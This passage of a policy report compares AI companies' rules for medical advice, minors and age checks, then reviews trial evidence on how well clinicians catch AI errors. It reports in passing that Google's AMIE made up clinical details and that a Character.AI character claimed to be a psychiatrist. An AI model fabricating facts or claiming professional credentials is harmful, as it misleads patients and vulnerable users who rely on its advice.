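Anthropic also waives review for some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or continuing a public benefit. A mistake in these decisions mostly costs the insurer or the state money. Approving a reduced amount doesn't count as wholly favourable, so a company can't avoid review by paying only part of a claim. Renewing a prescription isn't on the list of waivers, and it shouldn't be, because a patient can want a drug that will hurt her.

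Anthropic's rules used to be looser for business customers. In a 2025 update, the company stated that its high-risk requirements applied only to outputs that consumers see and not to dealings between businesses, so they arguably didn't cover software that helped an insurer's staff refuse a claim. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, and exempt business operations only if they don't advise or decide about a specific individual. A hospital may still give its doctors a Claude tool that suggests diagnoses, since the doctor can be the reviewer, but someone now has to tell the patient about it.

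Machines that act on the body have separate requirements. If Claude controls a device that adjusts a drug dose without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, and something other than the model must enforce the dose limits. The policy also lists changing a dose as a medical recommendation, which needs review beforehand. It doesn't explain how that review requirement applies to a device that adjusts doses without approval.

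### OpenAI leaves the timing open

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building or offering tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers also can't imply that the AI holds professional credentials.

The earlier wording covered any "provision" of such advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* described it as one way for AI companies to shift liability towards their users. Read literally, it might even have applied to a patient asking ChatGPT about her own tablets. The new wording is aimed at the people who build tools, which is fairer because, unlike the patient, they can hire a doctor.

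OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement". It could mean approving each answer, reading the conversations every morning, or only helping to design the product. A second rule forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include medicine, education and essential government services. OpenAI doesn't require the reviewer to be qualified or specify whether the review must happen before the action.

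| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part in medical advice | A qualified person, with a licence if the law requires it | A licensed professional |
| When | Before the advice reaches the person | Unspecified |
| Telling the person that AI was involved | Required | No general requirement in the usage policies |
| Exceptions | Some wholly favourable decisions | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners |

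The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy is looser than either. It bans automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in fields such as healthcare and social welfare if no human supervises them, but one person can supervise thousands of decisions without reading any.

OpenAI's vagueness has one advantage. In a state that allows it, a psychologist could give the man in crisis a chatbot built on OpenAI's model and check his conversations daily, which Anthropic's rule would probably forbid. Anthropic's rule is better for a prescription or a benefits decision, where there is usually time to check, because a customer can tell whether it is following the rule.

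### Do the companies' health products fit their policies?

The products for professionals fit these rules easily. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Clinicians free to verified clinicians in the United States, who remain responsible for all care decisions. Claude for Healthcare, which Anthropic launched in January 2026, can compare a patient's records with an insurer's rules and propose whether to approve a treatment, and the insurer then reviews the proposal. It can also sort patients' messages by urgency. Under Anthropic's policy, a qualified person should check that sorting if it determines who gets care first, and the check would use up some of the time saved.

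It is harder to tell which side of the line consumer products fall on. American subscribers to Claude's paid plans can connect their medical records, and Claude will explain test results in plain language, look for patterns and prepare questions for a doctor. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic product lead's examples of what people might ask, such as how a number has changed over time.

Suppose a woman's thyroid result arrives on her phone before her doctor has called. Claude can tell her what the test measures, which is general information. If it adds that her tiredness and this result suggest an underactive thyroid, it is interpreting her symptoms to offer a diagnosis. A start-up that used Claude to sell her that diagnosis would need a qualified person to review it first. Anthropic's own app gives its answers directly, with disclaimers and advice to see a professional.

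The policy applies to Anthropic's users, so this isn't strictly a breach. Anthropic can also say that it trains the model and controls the app, and that the woman knows she is asking a chatbot. But a start-up that gave her the same disclaimers would still need the reviewer. If unreviewed explanations are safe enough in Anthropic's app, Anthropic should publish the evidence and let customers who meet the same standard offer them too.

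OpenAI draws the line by stating what its product is for. Its *Health in ChatGPT* says users can compare a new result with earlier tests and get updates based on their records, but that the feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". That phrase matters legally, because a product's intended use largely determines whether the FDA treats it as a medical device. It probably has less effect on the people who ask ChatGPT about health, because many of them presumably want to know what is wrong with them. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that more than 300 million people a week ask such questions, up from 230 million in January.

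According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, eligible teenagers in the United States can also connect medical records, and Health is on by default, though a parent with a linked account can turn it off. ChatGPT has no access to records until the teenager signs in to a provider and gives permission. Still, the FDA's advisers wanted continuous clinician oversight before anyone of this age used an AI therapy device. Explaining a blood test is a much smaller task than therapy, but a girl with an eating disorder could also connect her weight and exercise data without a clinician knowing.

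### Three companies, three age rules

Anthropic doesn't let children use its own chatbot, but it lets its customers build products for children. In 2025, Google let teenagers use its Gemini app, as well as younger children whose parents managed their accounts, but it barred developers from using the Gemini programming interface in products aimed at under-18s. OpenAI lets children use ChatGPT from age 13 and also lets developers build products for children.

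Google's arrangement makes sense because a company knows its own chatbot best. The case for Anthropic's is that the developer of a school's AI tutor knows the pupils and can alert their teachers. But a small developer may have nobody who understands child safety, so this approach works only if Anthropic makes such developers take precautions.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic requires developers of products for minors to add safeguards. Its usage policy says these products must comply with its additional guidelines. The guidelines say developers "should" add safeguards, which "may include" age checks, filtering and monitoring, and must tell users that they are talking to AI. Anthropic audits these organisations periodically. It may ask one with a high violation rate to adopt the safeguards, and may suspend it if it refuses. Yet Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* describes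 the same safeguards as required. A developer could reasonably conclude that most of them are optional until children have already seen a lot of harmful material.

OpenAI has done more for teenagers in its own chatbot than it asks of its customers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced four principles for users aged 13 to 17:

- put their safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals;
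- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help;
- treat them neither as adults nor with condescension;
- be clear about what they can expect.

In August 2026 OpenAI built these rules into a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds teenagers to take breaks and encourages them to work through their homework. Parents with linked accounts get alerts in a few high-risk situations, and OpenAI is adding alerts about eating disorders. Axios expected the launch to revive the argument over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all (*OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

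A developer who builds a teenage companion on OpenAI's models must keep out sexual or violent role-play, dieting advice that could harm a minor, and similar content. The usage policies don't require parental alerts or break reminders, and they lack the teen version's ban on fostering dependence. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for filtering content, which it calls a starting point. The first six cover subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, but none is specifically about suicide, self-harm or emotional dependence, the harms at the centre of the lawsuits. The 14-year-old who asks a chatbot to be her friend would therefore have more protection in ChatGPT than the policies guarantee her in an app built on the same model.

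### Character.AI closes the chat

Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, went further than New York or California later did. On 29 October 2025, while families were suing it, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day, a limit it planned to lower. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters, and the company soon added interactive fiction in which they choose what happens next.

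This is the simplest of the companies' rules for children. The model doesn't have to distinguish a compliment from flattery or detect when a girl has become too attached, because the relationship can't develop. The drawback is that teenagers who found the conversations helpful lost them, and some who were attached to a character lost access to it within four weeks. Whether they are safer depends on where they went instead. A lonely 16-year-old who moved to a small app without an age check may well be worse off.

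The ban also did not protect vulnerable adults. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a character that claimed to be a psychiatrist, and that character would be at least as dangerous to the man in crisis as to a teenager.

### Who checks?

All these age rules depend on knowing who is a child. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system estimates age from signals such as the topics someone discusses and the times of day they log in. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct this with a selfie or an identity document. A teenager mistaken for an adult has little reason to report the error, which is the more dangerous of the two. OpenAI admits that the system isn't perfect, but the page gives no error rate for either mistake.

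Anthropic uses ages supplied by app stores in some American states, according to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. Gizmodo reports that the company announced in December 2025 that it would flag and deactivate accounts that seemed to belong to minors, and in April 2026 that some users would have to show identification. An adult whose account is deactivated by mistake can appeal. But a 16-year-old who mentions her age while describing self-harm needs to be given a helpline before her account is deactivated.

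Even when a company knows the user's age, its model may not follow the rules. OpenAI describes its principles for teenagers as intended behaviour. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly to the underlying model and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 responses harmful. Those prompts didn't go through a teenager's account, so the figure doesn't measure how ChatGPT treated users it knew to be minors. The study also predates ChatGPT's teen version and today's models.

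OpenAI now publishes its own tests of how new models handle difficult requests from under-18s, including on self-harm and eating disorders. This is progress because outsiders can compare one model with the next. But the tests don't cover emotional dependence. Testing for that would require simulating friendships over weeks, because a single reply can look harmless.

The rules on professional review are even harder to check. Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and can warn, restrict or suspend them. But it monitors what Claude writes, and the review happens afterwards on the customer's premises. A clinic where a doctor considers every recommendation could look the same to Anthropic as one where the doctor clicks "approve" forty times an hour. Before November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications. It replaced that requirement with monitoring, which is far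 better at detecting dangerous text than at detecting whether a doctor reviewed it.

### Rules that can change in a month

Companies can act much faster than legislatures. OpenAI told its models not to encourage emotional dependence in teenagers before most of California's second chatbot law took effect, and its rules also apply to teenagers in countries with no such law. The latest changes to its usage policies took effect a month after it announced them.

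A company can weaken a rule as quickly as it can strengthen one. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 revisions since February 2021. Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its rule. In January, Dataconomy (2026) quoted it as requiring professional review for "therapy, mental health, or other medical guidance". The November version is more precise and covers more business uses, but it waives review for some favourable decisions. These changes are mostly sensible, but nobody outside the company had to agree to them, and a patient who relied on the old wording has no obvious way to object.

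Company rules are most useful where no law applies, and for general chatbots that many therapy laws don't cover. They would be more useful if Anthropic and OpenAI asked customers in high-risk fields to record how often reviewers change the AI's output, inspected a sample of those records and published the results. A legislature could then make it harder for companies to drop their promises. Utah does this to a small extent by offering a legal defence to mental health chatbot companies that follow their filed safety policies.

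## Does review by a professional make people safer?

A doctor who reads every AI recommendation still protects patients only if she notices the mistakes, and most rules on using AI through a professional depend on her doing so. The evidence from trials, mostly in medicine, is mixed. Clinicians often do better with AI than without it, but they miss many of its errors, in some experiments half or more.

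### Where AI and clinicians did well together

The best evidence comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, AI decided whether one or two radiologists were needed and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Radiologists detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms with AI, but the trial didn't measure deaths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, puts the reduction in the radiologists' reading workload at 44 percent.

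The trial is strong evidence for using AI this way. But no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. The AI group also had fewer human readings, so extra professional review can't explain its better result.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps in screening because its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and decide, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits most of the results below.

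In Kenya, AI reviewed clinicians' work instead of the other way around. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Its tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and reads the notes as the clinical officer writes them. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one means there is advice she can choose to open. She must read a red alert before continuing, but she still makes the decision.

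*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians who had the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI staff ran the study.

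An independently led trial followed, although Penda staff took part too. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when officers had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of the patients whose officers had it and 2.0 percent of the other patients. Adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was also compatible with no effect.

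The tool may still greatly help a few patients. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that it had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A trial of this size would be unlikely to detect a benefit that rare.

The Kenyan clinicians also often didn't fully follow good advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Of the 1,000, the clinicians fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and didn't follow 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified, and at least 634 of those must have concerned sound advice. In this trial, the professionals' power to overrule the AI probably did patients more harm than good.

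### When the AI is wrong

Researchers measure how well professionals catch errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

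Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent. The averages cover all six patients, so the gap in the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large. The advice was optional, but about 70 percent of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

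A catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects. The most direct estimate comes from *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), in which 59 nurses and 9 doctors read short fictional cases and accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each. They accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 50 percent, even though on average they reported less trust in those than in the correct ones. They also rejected 16.5 percent of the correct recommendations.

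That rate is only a rough guide to what happens in practice. The participants came from an online panel that didn't independently verify their licences, no real patient could be hurt, and about half of the recommendations were wrong. A deployed system would make far fewer errors, and people tend to search less carefully for things they rarely find.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 study, shows how large this effect may be. Radiologists in routine screening, where cancer is rare, detected 61 percent of the cancers in a set of mammograms. When other radiologists read the same mammograms in an experiment where half the women had cancer, they detected 81 percent but raised many more false alarms. Experiments in which errors are common may therefore overstate how often professionals catch errors in practice. With AI support, the radiologists in the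 experiment detected only 75 percent of the cancers. The AI helped them find 16 cancers they had missed without it, but they missed 39 they had found without it.

Reviewers also have trouble noticing what the AI leaves out. Sánchez reports on ten British breast-screening readers who looked at examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their typical detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. A doctor who approves AI-written summaries faces a similar problem, because nothing on the page shows that a remark about side effects is missing.

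Some errors get past a reviewer because she would have made them herself. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors interview simulated patients. With AI suggestions on screen, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 percent of cases, against 62 percent without them. When the AI was wrong, their first choice matched its wrong suggestion 56 percent of the time. But doctors who couldn't see the suggestion made the same mistake 39 percent of the time. The gap between those two figures, which could be chance, is the possible effect of automation bias. The 39 percent suggests that some errors would survive even a reviewer who paid the AI no attention at all. (A co-author works for the company that makes the tool.)

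These problems are not unique to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Other failures are invisible to anyone who reviews one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation compared the model's predictions with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays. It found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors had used the model routinely without recognising how badly it performed.

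### Does the combination beat either one alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combining them tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate.

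Goh and colleagues' trial of difficult diagnoses, which Sánchez includes in his review, fits this pattern. Fifty American doctors scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent with only their usual resources, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez's review is newer than the meta-analysis, though he selected the studies himself and didn't pool them. He finds that AI helps clinicians with well-defined detection tasks but has not yet been shown to help with open-ended reasoning.

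These experiments used older models. If newer ones are more accurate than the reviewer at a task, a reviewer who only accepts or overrules each answer could make the results worse. Reviewers can still help when they have information the AI lacks. The call screeners in Allegheny County, who had just spoken to the person reporting a concern, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong.

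### What happens to the reviewer's own skill

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may slowly lose the ability to check it. Sánchez found only one source of direct evidence for this, a study by Budzyń and colleagues that followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. These doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months afterwards, that rate fell to 22.4 percent among patients they examined without AI.

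The drop is worrying, but the patients or the season may also have changed, and three months is too short to show that the drop lasts. A hospital would find it hard to notice this loss of skill, which researchers call deskilling, because results with the AI switched on could stay good for years.

AI may also teach clinicians. In the first Kenyan study, Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the tool's initial response was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who had it. These clinicians may have learned to avoid the errors, or only to write notes that didn't trigger a red response. AI Consult comments after the clinician has made her own attempt, while colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is still looking for them. That difference may affect how much they learn, as the Turkish pupils did worse with a chatbot that gave them answers than with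 one that gave them hints.

### Splitting the task: AMIE

Instead of asking a doctor to check everything, a service can let the AI do one part of a consultation directly and reserve another for her. Google designed a version of its medical chatbot AMIE in this way, and Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it. It works in three steps:

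1. AMIE interviews the patient by text about symptoms, medical history and medicines, and asks further questions to tell the possible diagnoses apart. A second AI program checks each reply and removes any individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient.
2. AMIE writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A doctor reads the note beside the full conversation and edits what she wants. She then either approves the message or arranges to see the patient.

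The AI interviews the patient directly, but a doctor reviews its advice before the patient receives it. Nobody has to watch the interview live, so one doctor can supervise many of them. However, a frightened patient who asks whether she has cancer gets no answer until the doctor has reviewed her case.

The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Two comparison groups, one of early-career doctors and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, interviewed the same actors under the same rule. AMIE withheld individual advice in 90 percent of consultations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (92 percent) and more often than the doctors (72 percent). In the other 10 percent, the evaluators thought AMIE came close to giving individual advice but never definitely gave it. Its leading diagnosis was right in 82 percent of scenarios,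 compared with 53 percent for the doctors and 63 percent for the other group.

Supervising doctors accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93 percent of scenarios. Each review took doctors about 40 percent less time than a full consultation by text had in an earlier study.

The supervising doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. But the doctors consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, which they could check against the conversation. This fits Sánchez's suggestion that professionals are better at checking facts than at second-guessing a diagnosis. Some doctors wanted to contact the patient directly, which the test didn't allow.

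Google later tested a different version of AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 adults before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version told patients about possible diagnoses, so the study didn't test withholding advice until a doctor approves it. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it, but never had to. The doctor stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90 percent of cases.

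The results are encouraging, but the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints, people without a computer, and people whose main language wasn't English. Having a doctor watch every conversation also doesn't save doctors any time. The patient's own clinician was supposed to review the conversation too, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read it or its summary before the appointment.

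In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen) announced a larger trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health that would compare Google's AI with standard practice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing.

### Two hundred outputs a day

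Suppose a doctor reviews 200 AI outputs a day, such as prescription renewals or replies to patients. Suppose 2 percent are wrong and she catches 60 percent of those. These figures are invented for illustration.

Of the 200 outputs the professional reviews each day, four are wrong. She catches an average of 2.4, and the other 1.6 reach patients. Over 250 working days, 400 wrong outputs reach patients, compared with 1,000 without her review. Her review is worth having, but patients are still far from safe. Even if she works eight hours without a break, she has less than two and a half minutes for each output.

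The table shows how many wrong outputs reach patients per day if the workload and catch rate change, with 2 percent still wrong.

| Outputs per day | Time for each | 80% caught | 60% caught | 40% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 minutes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 2.4 minutes | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 1.2 minutes | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

A doctor who has to hurry through more AI outputs probably catches a smaller share of the errors, which raises the risk to each patient. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 outputs contain an error. If her workload rises from 50 outputs to 400 and she catches 40 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, the risk that an error reaches any one patient triples, from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 1,000. If she still caught 80 percent, that risk would stay at 4 in 1,000, because the extra errors would be spread over more patients.

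The calculation so far leaves out any correct outputs she wrongly changes. She reviews 196 correct outputs a day, so if she wrongly changes just over 1 percent of them, she introduces as many errors as she removes. Choudhury's participants rejected 16.5 percent of correct recommendations. At that rate, she would reject 32 a day. A reviewer whose AI is nearly always right would presumably reject fewer, and some rejections only cause a delay. Still, anyone measuring catch rates should also count these mistakes.

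Poor review can also make an AI system look better than it is. Suppose a system for renewing prescriptions is wrong 4 percent of the time. Doctors who catch 90 percent of its errors will agree with it in 96.4 percent of cases on average, too few to pass Legion Health's first test in Utah, which requires over 98 percent agreement. Doctors who catch only 40 percent of its errors will agree with it in 98.4 percent of cases on average, so the same system would usually pass. An agreement rate therefore means little without a measure of how many errors the reviewers catch.

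### Who gets the blame?

The doctor in this example approves about 400 wrong outputs a year. A court that saw only one of these approvals could consider it careless, although perhaps no one could do much better at that pace.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if that person had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, stalled the plane. Much of the public blame fell on them rather than on the system that had left them so little practice.

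English social workers who take full responsibility for AI-written records are in a similar position, and doctors may soon be too. According to Sánchez, the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Utah reduces this risk for doctors by not disciplining them over AI renewals they haven't read, but patients can then no longer count on a doctor having checked the renewal.

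Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. Worse, he argues, the promise of oversight gives governments a reason to adopt algorithms they should have rejected, and lets them shift responsibility to frontline staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the algorithm.

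Medical evidence mostly supports Green's view of what reviewers can do. He also seems right to demand evidence beforehand, since a hospital or council can run a small test in a few weeks. But review that catches 60 percent of errors is much better than none, if it doesn't add many new ones. Defenders of human oversight can reasonably reply that oversight fails mainly because organisations do it badly, and that reviewers need more time, better training and real authority to refuse.

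More time should help reviewers, and a regulator could easily limit how many outputs each one handles in an hour, but it would have to guess what the limit should be. Choudhury and colleagues gave some participants 45 seconds per case and others no limit, but the two groups saw different cases, so the results don't isolate the effect of time.

The evidence for training is weaker. Twenty hours of AI training didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it. Long experience of reading mammograms helped the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. Organisations should probably choose reviewers who are experts in the task rather than rely on a short course about AI.

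Reviewers need the authority to reject the AI's advice, because without it they can only take the blame for its mistakes. The Kenyan clinicians had that authority but mostly used it to reject good advice. It seems to work best when the reviewer has her own source of information, as Allegheny's call screeners did. A doctor who approves AI renewals should therefore be able to phone the patient and have enough time to do so.

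None of these measures guarantees a good catch rate, so organisations need to measure it. A clinic could slip a few outputs with known errors into the doctor's queue each week, count how many she catches, and make sure that none reaches a patient. Airports test their security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to luggage X-rays. The planted errors might also keep her more alert, since radiologists found more cancers when cancers were more common. She would probably raise more false alarms too. If she catches only 40 percent of the errors, the clinic should shorten her queue or change what it asks her to check, and shouldn't tell patients that they are safe because a doctor approves everything.

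## What happens when people use AI with no professional involved?

Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a bad week have no doctor checking the answers. People who defend this usually argue that many of them would otherwise get no help. Researchers have measured how well people do with a chatbot, but they know much less about what the same people would have done without one.

### How common is it?

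Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. About 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three quarters of those who had used AI as a companion also had such a friendship.

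In an 11-country survey by the youth organisation Young Life, over a third of adolescents and young adults had an AI companion. Most of those with one said they could open up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). In the United States, 86 percent of children aged 9 to 17 use AI and nearly a quarter use it every day, according to Gallagher's *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (2026).

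Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who are online use companion bots for emotional or social purposes. That figure leaves out adults who don't use the internet, many of them old, and the other surveys include no one past young adulthood. We can therefore learn little from these surveys about how often someone like the woman with dementia talks to a chatbot.

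Health was the most popular topic among people seeking personal guidance on one chatbot platform, making up over a quarter of those conversations, according to research cited in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026).

### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, describes a University of Oxford experiment on unsupervised medical advice with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

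The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. People in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose how to respond and named the conditions they had considered.

The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

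| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot were more likely to name a relevant condition. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, the study's odds ratio implies that a little under half of the comparison group did.

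The chatbots made no measurable difference to what people decided to do. Participants chose the right response about 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models weren't very good at choosing the right response on their own either, averaging 56.3 percent.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in 9 of those the missing details never came up. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

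Participants were also hardly better at picking out the chatbots' correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7 percent were correct.

The participants were acting as patients, working from a page of text. A real patient can feel where it hurts and may describe it better, but she may also be frightened. When the researchers replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore have missed much of the problem.

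### Would today's models do better?

The experiment ran in the autumn of 2024, and models have improved greatly since. But all three models tested already named a relevant condition over 90 percent of the time when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge would have helped little with that part of the task. A better model would have to get more information from users and give advice that is easier to act on.

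Google's SymptomAI study suggests that AI agents can be designed to ask better questions about symptoms. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of an AI agent. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, either with the standard questions medical students learn or with questions the AI chose.

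The interviewing versions were about 28 percent more accurate on average, judged by whether their five most likely diagnoses included the one a clinician had given. Accuracy didn't clearly differ between AI that followed the standard questions and AI that chose its own. The AI also did better than doctors who read the same conversations but couldn't ask any questions themselves.

This study is large and its participants had real symptoms, but only 1,228 of them reported a clinician's diagnosis to check the AI's answers against. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model, and had no group without AI. A correct list of diagnoses also doesn't show that the user then acted sensibly. In the Oxford study, users didn't act on much of the good advice they received.

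Newer models don't reliably ask for the information they need, either. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on written medical conversations, stopping at different points to see what the model would advise next. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 33.5 percent of the time, even with a prompt meant to help. More often, they recommended care too early. So a fairly weak model can conduct a good interview if a developer builds it in, but a patient who opens a general chatbot may not get one.

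The Oxford experiment still needs repeating with current models and human users. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the register entry for a much larger trial, with 6,360 people, that compared AI with ordinary internet search. But that trial finished in July 2025, so it also tested models that are now more than a year old.

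### Is AI better than nothing?

The access argument for letting people use AI alone has three steps:

1. There aren't enough professionals for everyone who needs one.
2. If a rule says that AI may only act through a professional, people who can't get one receive no help.
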